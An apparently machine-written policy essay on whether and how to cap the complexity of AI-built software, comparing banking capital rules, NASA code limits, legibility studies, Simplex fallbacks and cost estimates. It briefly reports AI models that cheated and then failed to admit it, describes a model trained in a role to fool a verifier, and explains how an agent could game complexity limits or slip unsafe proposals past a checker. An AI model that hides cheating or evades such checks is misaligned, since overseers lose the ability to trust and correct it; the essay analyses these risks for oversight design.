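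Basel's internal ratings-based (IRB) approach sets capital requirements using a bank's own estimates. In *'Just Say No' to Machine Learning in IRB Models*, the law professor Hilary Allen argues for banning machine learning from the models that produce those estimates. Banks have plenty of data on credit cards and consumer loans, but hardly any on the failures of financial systems. Algorithms that learn from ordinary years tend to neglect the rare disasters that capital is meant to cover. If many banks buy their models from the same supplier, they will all underestimate the same risks.

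Allen also expects machine learning to give banks more ways to lower their capital requirements. A bank chooses the algorithm and the data, labels the data, then tunes and tests the model, and it can favour a low estimate at any stage. Supervisors may defer to a complicated computer model because it seems objective, which gives banks a reason to pick the model that is hardest to explain.

The argument about data is strong even for consumer loans, because ten years of records on a million credit cards may cover only one recession. The argument about incentives is also sound, but it isn't specific to machine learning, since German banks underestimated defaults using ordinary regressions. A ban would remove some opportunities for bias but leave the incentive in place. Its drawbacks would be limited, because Allen would still let banks use machine learning for their own lending decisions.

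Explanation tools don't fully answer Allen's objections. One common tool, Shapley values, divides a model's result among its inputs. Suppose a model gives a typical company a default probability of 1%, a company with heavy debt 3%, one with low profits 2%, and one with both problems 8%. Debt adds 2 percentage points if we count it before low profits and 6 if we count it after, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. Low profits add 1 or 5, so their value is 3. Together, the two values account for the 7-point difference between the company with both problems and a typical one. But if that company paid off its debt, its default probability would fall by 6 points, not 4. Shapley values explain a result the model has already given, but they don't predict how that result would change if the inputs changed.

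European supervisors allow banks to use machine learning in their internal models under certain conditions. In July 2025 the ECB (2025) announced a revised guide that clarifies how banks may do so. The guide is meant to ensure that these models are adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity, according to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models* reports that a later update kept these expectations. At least one large bank, Intesa Sanpaolo of Italy, has used machine learning to calculate its capital requirement for credit risk.

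Guidance elsewhere is thinner. In the BIS paper *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed six documents on model management issued by authorities in five countries. Most require banks to document, test and understand their models, but only a couple mention explainability directly. Banks would struggle to meet many of the existing requirements with complex AI models. The methods for explaining such models can also be inaccurate, unstable or even misleading.

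Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would nevertheless accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance. According to a summary of the proposals on the banking-law site CDBF, performance should be significantly better than that of simpler models, and banks should compensate with measures such as closer monitoring or automatic shutdown. For capital requirements, the BIS paper suggests limiting complex models to certain kinds of risk or applying an output floor to them.

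Testing whether a model's performance justifies its complexity makes sense for a model that predicts consumer defaults, because results arrive every month. A capital model needs to perform well in the next crisis, which a bank can't demonstrate in advance, so the output floor is a more dependable safeguard for capital models than a performance test.

### Limiting losses without understanding

An output floor limits the damage from a bad model even if no supervisor understands it. Capital does the same for the whole bank, whether the losses come from a flawed model or bad luck. Engineers use the same principle when they build a bridge to carry several times its expected load. Unlike a complexity cap, these protections suggest that safety margins could sometimes replace understanding.

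Developers can give an AI-built system a safety margin by restricting what it can do. If a company lets a payment program draw only on an account that never holds more than 20,000, and a person has to approve each refill, the program can't lose more than 20,000 before somebody looks at it, whatever is wrong with the program. The company can also keep the previous version ready so it can switch back within minutes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarize similar international guidance for insurance supervisors, under which an AI system that can't be relied on in unexpected conditions should fail safely or pass the decision to a person.

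Choosing the size of the margin is harder for software than for a bank. A bank can't lose more than its total assets, so capital of 5% of assets has a clear meaning. A program has no balance sheet, so someone has to work out the worst it could do. That requires understanding everything the program is connected to, though not every line of its code.

Safety margins can't absorb some kinds of harm. A reserve can replace lost money, but it can't make leaked medical records private again. Margins can also fail at the same time. A backup doesn't help if it contains the same faulty component as the main system, and if a thousand companies use that component, they may all need help on the same day. Safety margins are therefore a good substitute for understanding a system only where the possible harm is limited and reversible.

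### Measuring a bank and changing its structure

A capital ratio measures a bank but doesn't make it simpler. A bank can meet a 5% leverage ratio and still have hundreds of subsidiaries and a trading book that no director understands. A complexity cap on an AI-built system would change the system itself. The closest equivalents in banking are structural rules, which forbid banks from combining certain kinds of business.

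The best-known structural rule is the American Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated deposit-taking banks from firms that issue and trade securities. The Volcker rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bars banks from proprietary trading, which means trading for their own profit rather than for customers.

Evidence that the leverage ratio predicted bank failures in 2008 therefore supports using simple measures of complicated banks. The equivalent for AI would be a simple measure of complicated software. The evidence doesn't support a cap on complexity, and arguing for one from banking history would require evidence that structural rules worked.

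Haldane and Madouros make that case on the grounds that a plain prohibition doesn't depend on a model being right. They note that Glass-Steagall was only 37 pages long, compared with 848 for Dodd-Frank, and lasted 60 years longer than Basel II. But a rule's longevity doesn't prove that it prevents failures. Glass-Steagall was still in force when more than 600 American banks failed between 1989 and 1993, since separating banks from the securities business doesn't prevent bad loans. The law's effect in the 1930s is also hard to isolate because, as Haldane and Madouros recount, investors were already pressing banks to break themselves up, and the two largest began selling their brokerage businesses in 1933.

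The Volcker rule's prohibition fits in one sentence, but by 2012 the consultation document alone had 298 pages. Much of the difficulty is that banks may still buy bonds to sell to customers. A dealer who expects customers next week and a trader who expects the price to rise can make the same purchase, so the regulator has to judge its purpose. A limit on software would be easier to enforce if it depended on something an inspector could observe.

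Haldane and Madouros also suggest taxing complexity, as a milder alternative to forbidding it. They argue that complexity makes a bank's risks harder for everyone to monitor, yet the Basel rules in effect subsidized it by setting lower capital requirements for banks with internal models. The same reasoning applies to a company that saves money by shipping software nobody understands, if much of the harm from its failures falls on other people. The reasoning is much weaker for a program that can harm only its owner.

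### Whether people need to read the code

Some computer scientists think that code doesn't need to be readable by humans. They argue that AI writes readable programs today because it learned from ours, but that training that rewards results will produce code that works better but is harder to read. Chess and Go programs changed in a similar way when they began to learn by playing against themselves. With such code, people would study a program from the outside, as a biologist studies an animal, and ask an AI to analyse or change it when necessary.

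Programmers already run machine code that almost nobody reads. They write in a readable language, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code by fixed rules. People inspect and change the readable version. If an AI produces unreadable code from a few vague sentences, people have no such version to work with. A precise statement of what the code does, with a computer-checked proof, could serve that purpose for the behaviour it covers.

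The opposing view is that some people must always be able to check what AI has built and step in, even when AI does the job better than they could. Its supporters add that readable code won't come about by itself, because developers can easily reward an AI for passing tests but can't easily measure whether a person could understand and build on its code.

The disagreement is mostly about whether we can rely on the AI to explain or repair its own work. AISI's results are a reason for caution. Models that had tried to cheat did not consistently admit it when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A company that can learn about its software only from the AI that wrote it is in much the same position as a supervisor who has only the bank's own model.

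That doesn't mean people have to read everything. The need is greatest where a failure would do serious harm and no proof or safety margin covers it. The comparison with chess is also weaker than it looks, because the rules of chess define winning, so nobody has to understand a move to know whether it worked. With software, people often discover what they want only after they have used it, and somebody then has to know what to change in it.

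## Ways to cap complexity and whether they keep systems legible

A complexity cap needs a measure that an inspector can apply, and developers will change whatever it counts. A regulator or company could limit the size and branching of code, test whether people understand it, or charge for complexity. It could also keep a simple fallback alongside the complex part, or cap complexity only in the parts that matter most.

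An invented example helps compare these designs. A bank processes 200,000 payments a day, and an AI agent has written the program that decides which ones to delay so that staff can check them for fraud. The program has 30,000 lines of ordinary code and delays about 1,000 payments a day. Rent and wages arrive late if it delays legitimate payments, and customers lose money that the bank may never recover if it lets fraudulent ones through.

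### Limits on branching and length

The best-known measure of branching is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a piece of code. We draw the code as a diagram of steps joined by arrows, then calculate:

cyclomatic complexity = arrows − steps + 2

Suppose one function in the bank's program checks whether the payee is new and, if so, whether the amount is over 1,000. It delays the payment if both are true and sends it otherwise. The diagram has five steps: the two checks, "delay", "send" and the end. Two arrows leave each check, and one runs to the end from each of "delay" and "send", which makes six arrows. The complexity is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. For code like this, it always equals the number of yes-or-no checks plus one.

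*SWE-220*, a requirement in NASA's software handbook, limits the cyclomatic complexity of every safety-critical component to 15. Analysis tools calculate the value, and assurance staff confirm it. A component can exceed 15 only if a manager or technical authority reviews the case and records why. Much of the reason for the limit is testing, because a function with a complexity of 15 needs at least 15 tests to cover its independent paths.

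The "Power of Ten" rules restrict more than branching. Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, proposed them at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for safety-critical programs in the language C:

1. Use only simple control flow, with no jumps and no functions that call themselves.
2. Give every loop a fixed upper bound that a tool can verify.
3. Do not claim new memory after the program has started up.
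4. Keep each function to one printed page, or about 60 lines.
5. Include an average of at least two assertions per function, which check for conditions that should never occur.
6. Make each variable visible only to the part of the program that needs it.
7. Check the values that go into each function and the values that come out.
8. Make little use of the preprocessor, which rewrites code before the compiler sees it.
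9. Restrict pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses.
10. Turn on every compiler warning, run an analysis tool daily, and accept no warnings from either.

Most coding guidelines contain well over 100 rules and have little effect on what developers do. Holzmann wanted a set short enough to remember and precise enough for tools to check, since people often can't review hundreds of thousands of lines by hand. Some of the rules help readers directly. Rule 6, for instance, leaves fewer places to look when a variable has the wrong value. But many of them mainly make code easier for tools to analyse and test. Rule 8 discourages switches that include or leave out sections of code, because ten such switches can produce 1,024 versions of a program.

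An AI agent could meet all these limits without making the bank's program any easier to understand. A function with 30 yes-or-no checks has a complexity of 31. The agent can split it into three functions of ten checks, each with a complexity of 11, and add a short function that runs them in turn. Every function is now within the limits, but the program still has the same 30 checks, and a reader has to look through four functions instead of one to follow them.

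NASA recommends splitting functions that exceed the limit. Splitting helps if each part has a purpose that someone can understand separately, but an arbitrary split gets the same score as a sensible one. The 60-line rule has the same weakness, since the bank's program could comply by having 500 functions of 60 lines each. A critique on a University of Otago website, *NASA has a list of 10 rules for software development*, argues that the limit should apply to how much a programmer has to read and understand at once.

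The agent could also move the decisions out of the code and into a table, with an entry for every combination of 200 countries, 10 payment types, 24 hours of the day, 10 ranges of amount and 6 kinds of customer. Each of the 2,880,000 entries would be either "delay" or "send". The code only has to look up an entry, so its complexity is 1, but nobody can say why a particular entry has its value. Basel's 1996 rule on trading risk had a similar defect, because its text was short but the banks' models contained millions of parameters.

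### How well code metrics track understanding

Cyclomatic complexity would be a poor guide to legibility even if developers never tried to get around the limit. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, showed 63 developers up to eight short pieces of code each. The developers said whether they understood each piece, and if they said yes, they answered three questions about it. The researchers compared the 444 results with 121 metrics of the code, its documentation and the developer's experience. None of the metrics correlated significantly with understanding. Combinations of metrics did better, but not well enough for practical use.

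In one of their examples, four lines of code fetch a website's cookies, record them and attach them to a request. The lines have clear names and no branches, so they would score as easy on any metric of readability or branching. But a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the function that fetches the cookies might fail, return nothing or change something elsewhere.

A newer metric, cognitive complexity, is meant to reflect the reader's effort by adding a penalty for nesting. A loop with a condition inside it scores 3, with 1 for the loop and 2 for the nested condition. A plain choice among three options scores only 1, although both have a cyclomatic complexity of 3.

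In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) combined data from ten studies, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code. People took longer to understand code with higher cognitive complexity and rated it as harder. The results were mixed on whether they also understood it less correctly. Correctness matters more than speed for legibility, because a slow reader can still change the bank's program safely as long as they understand it correctly.

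Muñoz Barón and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of programming exams, in which cyclomatic complexity was related to how well students worked out a program's output but not to how well they explained its purpose. So a metric might track how well people can predict what code will do, yet be a poor guide to how well they can explain it.

Later results are less encouraging. Lavazza (2023) found that models based on one or two code measures predicted understandability with an average error of about 30%, and that cognitive complexity offered no substantial improvement over older measures. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, tested perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of code. It had no significant correlation with people's understanding of 50 Java methods. Across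 171 changes that reviewers had requested to make code clearer, perplexity was higher before the change in only 47% of cases, about what chance would produce.

This is difficult partly because people often disagree about which code is hard to understand. A method from a phone app may be obvious to someone who writes phone apps but obscure to another good programmer. *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of how programmers read unfamiliar code, points out that even the cognitive complexity metric is calculated from the code alone.

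These studies used short pieces of code, so they can't rule out that a cap would catch the very worst functions. NASA also cites research in which the most complex functions tended to contain the most defects. A numerical limit may therefore make software more reliable, but there is much less reason to think that keeping every function's score below 15 will help people understand the whole system.

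### Short rules that are hard to apply

The same problem arises when an AI writes a staff policy instead of a program. One version might tell staff to delay any payment that is unusual for the customer. Another might tell them to delay any payment over 1,000 to a payee the customer has not paid in the past two years. The first is shorter, but staff must decide what "unusual" means before they can apply it.

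In *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, Colliard and Georg (2020) measure the complexity of banking rules by treating a regulation as an algorithm that takes in a bank's balance sheet and produces a decision, such as a fine. They count its operators, such as "plus" or "if", and its operands, which are the quantities and concepts the operators work on. Shorter rules are not always less complex by these measures, because they can rely on more abstract concepts. Some parts of the Dodd-Frank Act are about the same length but have very different complexity scores.

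Longer rules can also be less complex than they look. Each extra risk weight in a rule like Basel I adds less complexity than the one before, because the reader repeats the same multiplication and addition each time.

Colliard and Georg distinguish how hard a rule is to understand from how many things it has to regulate and how much work it takes to carry out. They calculate their measures from the rule's text and intend them to capture the first two. To test this, they propose giving people randomly generated capital rules and a bank's balance sheet, then recording how long they take to calculate the ratio and how often they get it wrong. Their 2020 paper does not report running this experiment. The experiment would also test only whether people can apply a rule, not whether they could explain it or change it safely.

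### Testing people instead of code

A regulator could test legibility directly. Engineers who did not build the system would get a fixed time, perhaps three days, to study its code and documents. They would then have to explain the system, predict its behaviour and change it without breaking it. An independent assessor would choose the engineers and set the questions.

For the bank's program, the assessor might ask the engineers why it delayed a particular rent payment, then show them 40 new payments and ask which ones it would delay. The mix of payments matters because the program delays only 0.5% of all payments, so someone who knew nothing about it could answer "send" every time and be right 99.5% of the time. If half of the 40 are payments the program delays, a person who guesses has about a one-in-900 chance of getting 30 or more right. Finally, the engineers might have to change the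 program so that no payment to a hospital waits longer than an hour, and the assessor would run hidden tests to see whether anything else had changed.

Competent engineers differ, so one engineer's result isn't enough. Suppose 80% of competent engineers would pass the test on a clear program and 30% would pass it on an obscure one. Testing five engineers and requiring at least three to pass would lower the obscure program's chance of passing from 30% to 16% and raise the clear program's from 80% to 94%.

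Nobody could read all of a very large system in three days, so the assessor would have to choose parts at random. If the bank's program has 50 modules and five of them are impossible to follow, a random sample of ten has a 69% chance of including at least one of those five. With a sample of 20, the chance is 93%.

Companies would try to influence such a test. They could recommend friendly engineers, coach them on likely questions, or have an AI write a guide that covers little beyond the exam. The assessor can counter most of this by choosing the people, modules and payments without telling the company in advance. AI tools are harder to counter because an agent might make the change for an engineer who doesn't understand the system. The assessor could reasonably let engineers use AI for the change, as they would in real work, but not for the explanations and predictions.

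A pass also goes out of date as the AI rewrites the program, so the engineers would have to repeat the test after a set amount of change. Muñoz Barón and colleagues consider it infeasible to run an experiment on people every time someone writes new code, so they want a reliable metric instead. That is a good objection to testing all software, but a weaker one to testing a few systems whose failure would do serious harm. This is the only one of the five designs that measures legibility directly.

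### Charging for complexity

A charge for complexity would let developers build complex systems if they thought the benefits justified the price. When Haldane and Madouros proposed such a charge for banks in 2012, no regulator explicitly imposed one. The closest equivalent was the capital surcharge on the largest banks, which partly reflects how complex and interconnected their balance sheets are.

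A charge on the bank's program could avoid one defect of NASA's limit if it applied to the total complexity of all functions instead of to each function separately. Splitting the function with 30 questions into four pieces raises its total from 31 to 34, so the agent would gain nothing by splitting it.

The bank could still reduce the charge by moving branches into lookup tables, though. If the program's total complexity is 6,000 and the charge is 50 a year per point, the bank pays 300,000. Moving half of the branches into tables would save it 150,000 and make the program harder to understand. The regulator could charge for tables too, but it would have to decide how many entries are as hard to understand as one branch, and the research on metrics gives no basis for an answer. A charge based on how many hours outside engineers needed to pass a comprehension test would be harder to avoid.

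Haldane and Madouros's argument for plain prohibitions also counts against a charge on complexity. A charge works only if the regulator sets roughly the right price, and the harm from an unreadable program is at least as hard to price as the risk of a loan.

A charge also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the system, because a company can just pay it. That may be acceptable if the bank compensates every customer whose payment it wrongly delays, but not if a failure could do irreversible harm.

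### A simple fallback beside the complex part

The computer scientist Lui Sha took another approach in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two programs that sort lists. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. We run the fast one and allow it only to rearrange items. A simple checker then goes through the finished list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct no matter how the fast program works or who wrote it.

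Usually there is no such easy way to check a decision. In Sha's "Simplex architecture" for machines such as aircraft, the system instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the complex controller's next command, and rejects the command if it couldn't. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

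Engineers now use the same arrangement with neural networks. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied it to a balancing pendulum and a small rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, isolating the safety monitor and the simple controller from the network. The fallback prevented faults that the network would have caused. But switching back and forth between controllers can itself make a machine unstable, and engineers have to design a separate switching rule for each system.

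The bank could put three limits around its program:

- It can't delay a payment for more than four hours unless a member of staff agrees.
- It can't delay more than 2,000 payments a day.
- It must always delay payments of more than 10,000 to a new payee.

If the program is about to break any of them, the bank switches to the third rule alone and sends everything else. An inspector could understand this arrangement in a few minutes and work out how much harm it allows.

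The inspector still wouldn't know why the program delays one payment and not another. The program could delay 2,000 payments from the same poor neighbourhood every day without reaching a limit. It could also send any number of fraudulent payments of 9,000. A rover can usually stop safely, but a bank has no harmless default, because delaying every payment and sending every payment both hurt customers.

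The output floor has a similar structure. It stops a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets from falling too far below the standardised figure. In both cases, a simple calculation limits a complex one that the overseer may not understand. But the floor limits only a bank's total, whereas a Simplex monitor checks each command. A floor can also bind for years, during which the bank's model has no effect on its total requirement. If a Simplex fallback took over for that long, the complex controller would be useless.

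According to Sha, the complex part must not be able to corrupt the fallback, and the fallback must act in time and work despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The checks must also cover repeated attempts. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if a checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, a program that submits ten unsafe proposals has a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

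If the same AI wrote both the complex part and the fallback, the two may share mistakes. Nuclear plants face a similar problem with identical copies of software. The established defence is to use different designs, according to *GURU* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents in critical engineering.

### Limits on critical functions and interfaces

People may only need to understand the parts of a system that can do serious harm and the interfaces through which other parts influence them. NASA's limit of 15 already applies only to safety-critical components. Sha describes a similar division in aircraft, where an autopilot certified to the highest safety level takes commands from a guidance system whose complexity limits it to a lower level.

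At the bank, the critical function is the one that holds or releases a payment. The bank could limit that function to 200 lines and allow the rest of the program to send it only three things: the payment's number, the word "delay" or "send", and one of 12 reasons. People could then understand the function and its messages completely, however complicated the rest of the program became.

Structure and Guarantees, a blog about formal verification, takes this idea much further. It describes a hypothetical automated factory for which people specify only what it must produce and what harm it must avoid. The software inside could be incomprehensible to people, because computer-checked proofs would show that the factory meets its specification. The blog acknowledges that writing the right specification would be hard.

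Another post on Structure and Guarantees suggests changing a system's surroundings so that a simpler system will do. Many websites, for example, now offer a separate interface for programs so that they don't have to interpret pages designed for people. The bank could similarly ask business customers to choose each payment's purpose from a list of 50, so that its program wouldn't have to interpret free text. Unlike splitting functions or filling tables, this would remove complexity instead of moving it.

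Developers can evade a limit on critical functions by classifying a function as non-critical, so someone else should decide which functions are critical. They can also meet a limit on interfaces with messages that are short but hard to interpret. For example, the program might send a risk score between 0 and 1,000 instead of a reason, and the meaning of that score depends on everything that went into calculating it.

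Limits on the size of each part can increase the number of possible connections between parts. Ten modules have 45 possible pairs, and 500 small functions have 124,750. The bank could allow each function to exchange data with at most five others, which would reduce the maximum to 1,250. But functions can also affect one another through stored records. One might mark a customer as high-risk after a late-night payment, and another might read that mark a month later and delay the customer's rent payment. Neither function calls the other, so a programmer who read only one of them would not find the cause of the delay.

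The 2013 Ford Fusion had a failure of this kind. Its software restricted the flow of engine coolant as designed, usually without harm, but in rare cases the restriction combined with the coolant's pressure and other conditions, and the coolant could boil. The presentation *Complexity Awareness as a First Class Citizen* (2024) attributes this to interactions that the designers had overlooked. Limiting the complexity of each part would not have revealed the problem, but testing whether people could predict how the whole cooling system would behave might have.

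### What current rules require

Some version of most of these designs is already in use, though seldom to make AI-built systems legible.

| Design | In use | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on branching and length | NASA's limit of 15 | A limit on the complexity of a whole AI-built system |
| Test on people | Research experiments | A test that a system must pass before anyone may use it |
| Charge on complexity | Surcharges on the largest banks, which partly reflect complexity | A direct charge on banks or software |
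| Simple fallback | The Boeing 777's second controller; the output floor for banks | A required fallback for every high-risk AI-built system |
| Limits on critical parts and interfaces | NASA's limit, which covers only safety-critical components | Clear interfaces around software that people can't read |

Engineering standards mostly require code or documents with certain properties. According to NASA, the international standards for software in cars (ISO 26262) and medical devices (IEC 62304) call for coding guidelines that keep complexity low. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that the avionics standard DO-178C requires developers to use a coding standard that constrains complexity, but lets them choose which one. NASA also requires that safety-critical software be able to put a system into a safe state. A team could meet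 all these requirements with AI-written code that nobody on the team could explain.

A few rules do mention understanding. Basel II requires a bank's directors and senior managers to have a general understanding of its system for rating borrowers, and most of the guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed tells banks to understand their models. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let the people who oversee them understand their capacities and limitations. But the Act does not class detecting financial fraud as high-risk, so this requirement would probably not apply to the bank's program. None of these rules requires anyone to prove their understanding by explaining the system to an outsider, predicting what it will do or changing it safely.

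## What a complexity cap would cost

A complexity cap could make a system work less well, take up skilled people's time, delay the system's release and push work towards builders the cap doesn't cover. It could also save money, mainly on maintenance. The harm would vary widely between systems, because the best simple design sometimes works as well as a complicated one and sometimes works far worse.

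### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Much of the evidence on performance comes from models that use tables of data to predict things such as which borrowers will default. People can follow how an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, reaches its predictions. A black-box model is either too complicated to follow or secret.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the most accurate models need not be black boxes, as many researchers had assumed, particularly for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs, yet Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are just as accurate. Using so many inputs also makes errors more likely. If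 clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Interpretability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But researchers who could follow how a model made its predictions found and corrected errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

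*Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious, but some recent comparisons support Rudin. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an interpretable model scored 0.8430 and the best black box scored 0.8440.

Some comparisons do find a difference in accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were slightly more accurate.

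Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabTune* (2025) reports that a new kind of large neural network for tables scores 2 to 4 percentage points higher than boosted trees, which were among the strongest black boxes in 2018. But two networks of this kind showed almost no advantage in the heart-disease comparison.

Developers may be able to make such networks easier to inspect without losing accuracy. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of known cases. On 55 datasets, this version did about as well as existing networks. A user can see which known cases contributed to a prediction, but not how the rest of the network determined their relevance.

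Simplicity can also increase computing time instead of reducing accuracy. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods that search for the sparsest models take much longer to train.

For predictions from tabular data, a complexity cap would probably reduce accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and might not reduce it at all. A developer can measure the loss by building one model within the cap and one without it, then comparing their accuracy.

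The trade-off is clearer inside language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers trained small models with most of their connections set to zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing more connections made a model of a given size easier to understand but less capable. A larger model can recover some of the loss, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such training needs much more computing power. Keeping these models interpretable is also hard beyond tens of millions of active connections, far fewer than the billions in a leading model.

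### Training AI to give answers people can check

An OpenAI experiment measured what is lost by making an AI's answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) first trained a language model on grade-school math problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

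The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the large model in a helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in a separate role for wrong solutions that it rated as correct. The wrong solutions gave the verifier harder examples to learn from. After several rounds, contractors could judge solutions from the helpful role as accurately as those the model had written before any of this training.

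According to a later paper, the model trained this way got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a "legibility tax". The figures come from GPT-4-generation models working on problems that are easy for current models, so they don't show how large the tax is now.

The later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), splits the job between a "solver", which learns only to get the right answer, and a "translator", which rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. A model trained with roughly the 2024 method got 22.3%.

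The tax almost vanished in this experiment, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They suggest the older method may have done badly partly because its model had to write a checkable solution without first working through the problem.

A readable translation of a solution is enough in math, because a correct argument is useful even if the solver found the answer another way. But in software, the unreadable program may still be the one that runs, so the developer would have to run the readable version instead or prove that the two behave identically.

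### Radio chips with strange shapes

A cap would do the most harm where the best designs look nothing like those people make. *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* describes how Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues designed antennas, filters and other parts of wireless chips. A neural network predicts how a shape will behave, and a second algorithm varies the shapes and tests which work best. The researchers made a handful of the chips, which worked. The project's leader, Kaushik Sengupta, said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

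USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a later method that uses several of a chip's metal layers instead of the one used in earlier work. The extra layers are a large part of why its chips perform better and take up much less space. Designers would lose these gains under a rule that allowed only shapes an engineer could explain, and the loss would grow as algorithms search through more possibilities.

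The chips work better, however, because the algorithm tries shapes that no engineer would think of, not because the chips are hard to understand. A cap would also add little safety here, since an antenna has one fixed job and engineers can measure how well it performs. If they need an antenna for another frequency, they can run the algorithm again instead of modifying the old design.

### How long it takes to read AI-written code

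The human time a complexity cap would require is easiest to see in a large program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. One engineer oversaw up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once, which would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and whose company now belongs to Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

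| Code | Lines | Hours to read at 400 lines an hour | Working weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zig version | 535,496 | 1,339 | 33 |
| New Rust version | about 780,000 | 1,950 | 49 |
| Rust code in "unsafe" blocks | about 27,000 | 68 | 1.7 |

Four hundred lines an hour is near the top of the useful range. In a study summarized by the blogger Mike Conley, reviewers who read more slowly than that found more defects than average. Above 450 lines an hour, they found fewer than average in 87% of cases. They also became much less effective after about an hour. CMCrossroads' *Largest case study code reviews ever* advises reading fewer than 500 lines an hour, and no more than 400 at a time.

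At three productive hours a day, one person would need 650 working days, more than two and a half years, to read the Rust version once. Twenty people could split the work and finish in six and a half weeks, but none of them would have read the whole program. At $100 an hour, the reading would cost $195,000, more than the price of having the AI write the code. These estimates use reading speeds for finding defects, and a reader who must also be able to explain the program and change it safely may need longer.

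Bun is a favourable case because a translation of a known program is easier to trust than a new program, which has no original to compare it with. Sumner kept the structure of the original, so anyone who understood the Zig code could find their way around the Rust code. The team also had a test suite of about a million checks, written in a third language, that could run on both versions. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, but mostly checked that AI reviewers were catching the differences.

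Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. One line checked a result and also added a file to a list. Zig runs the code inside such a check in every version of a program, but Rust leaves the whole check out of the version users get. In that version the file was missing from the list, although the developers' own version worked. Someone carefully comparing the two lines could easily have missed this.

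People may not have to read everything, though. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors except in blocks that programmers mark "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Bun's Rust code. Someone worried mainly about memory errors could read those blocks in about 68 hours, plus time for any surrounding code needed to understand them. This reduction in reading is the main advantage of capping only the critical parts of a system.

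### Delay and competition

Users go without a new version's improvements while people read its code. The Zig version of Bun leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time it built a certain 60-module project, so after 2,000 builds it was using 6.7 gigabytes, compared with 0.6 for the Rust version. If the team had waited 49 weeks for one person to read the code, users would have had that leak for those 49 weeks, along with many of the other 128 bugs that the new release fixes.

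But careful teams already wait before a release. Sumner merged the new code on May 14, and it was still only a preview on July 8, although Anthropic had started using it in one of its products in June. Twenty people could have finished reading the code in those eight weeks, so a requirement to read it need not have delayed the full release.

The cost to a company depends a lot on whether its competitors face the same rule. Suppose two rivals each earn 10 million a year, and each would have to spend 1 million to have people read and test its software. If only one does, the other releases new features sooner and takes 2 million of the first company's profit.

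| | Profit of first company | Profit of second company |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reads its code | 10 million | 10 million |
| Only the first reads its code | 7 million | 12 million |
| Both read their code | 9 million | 9 million |

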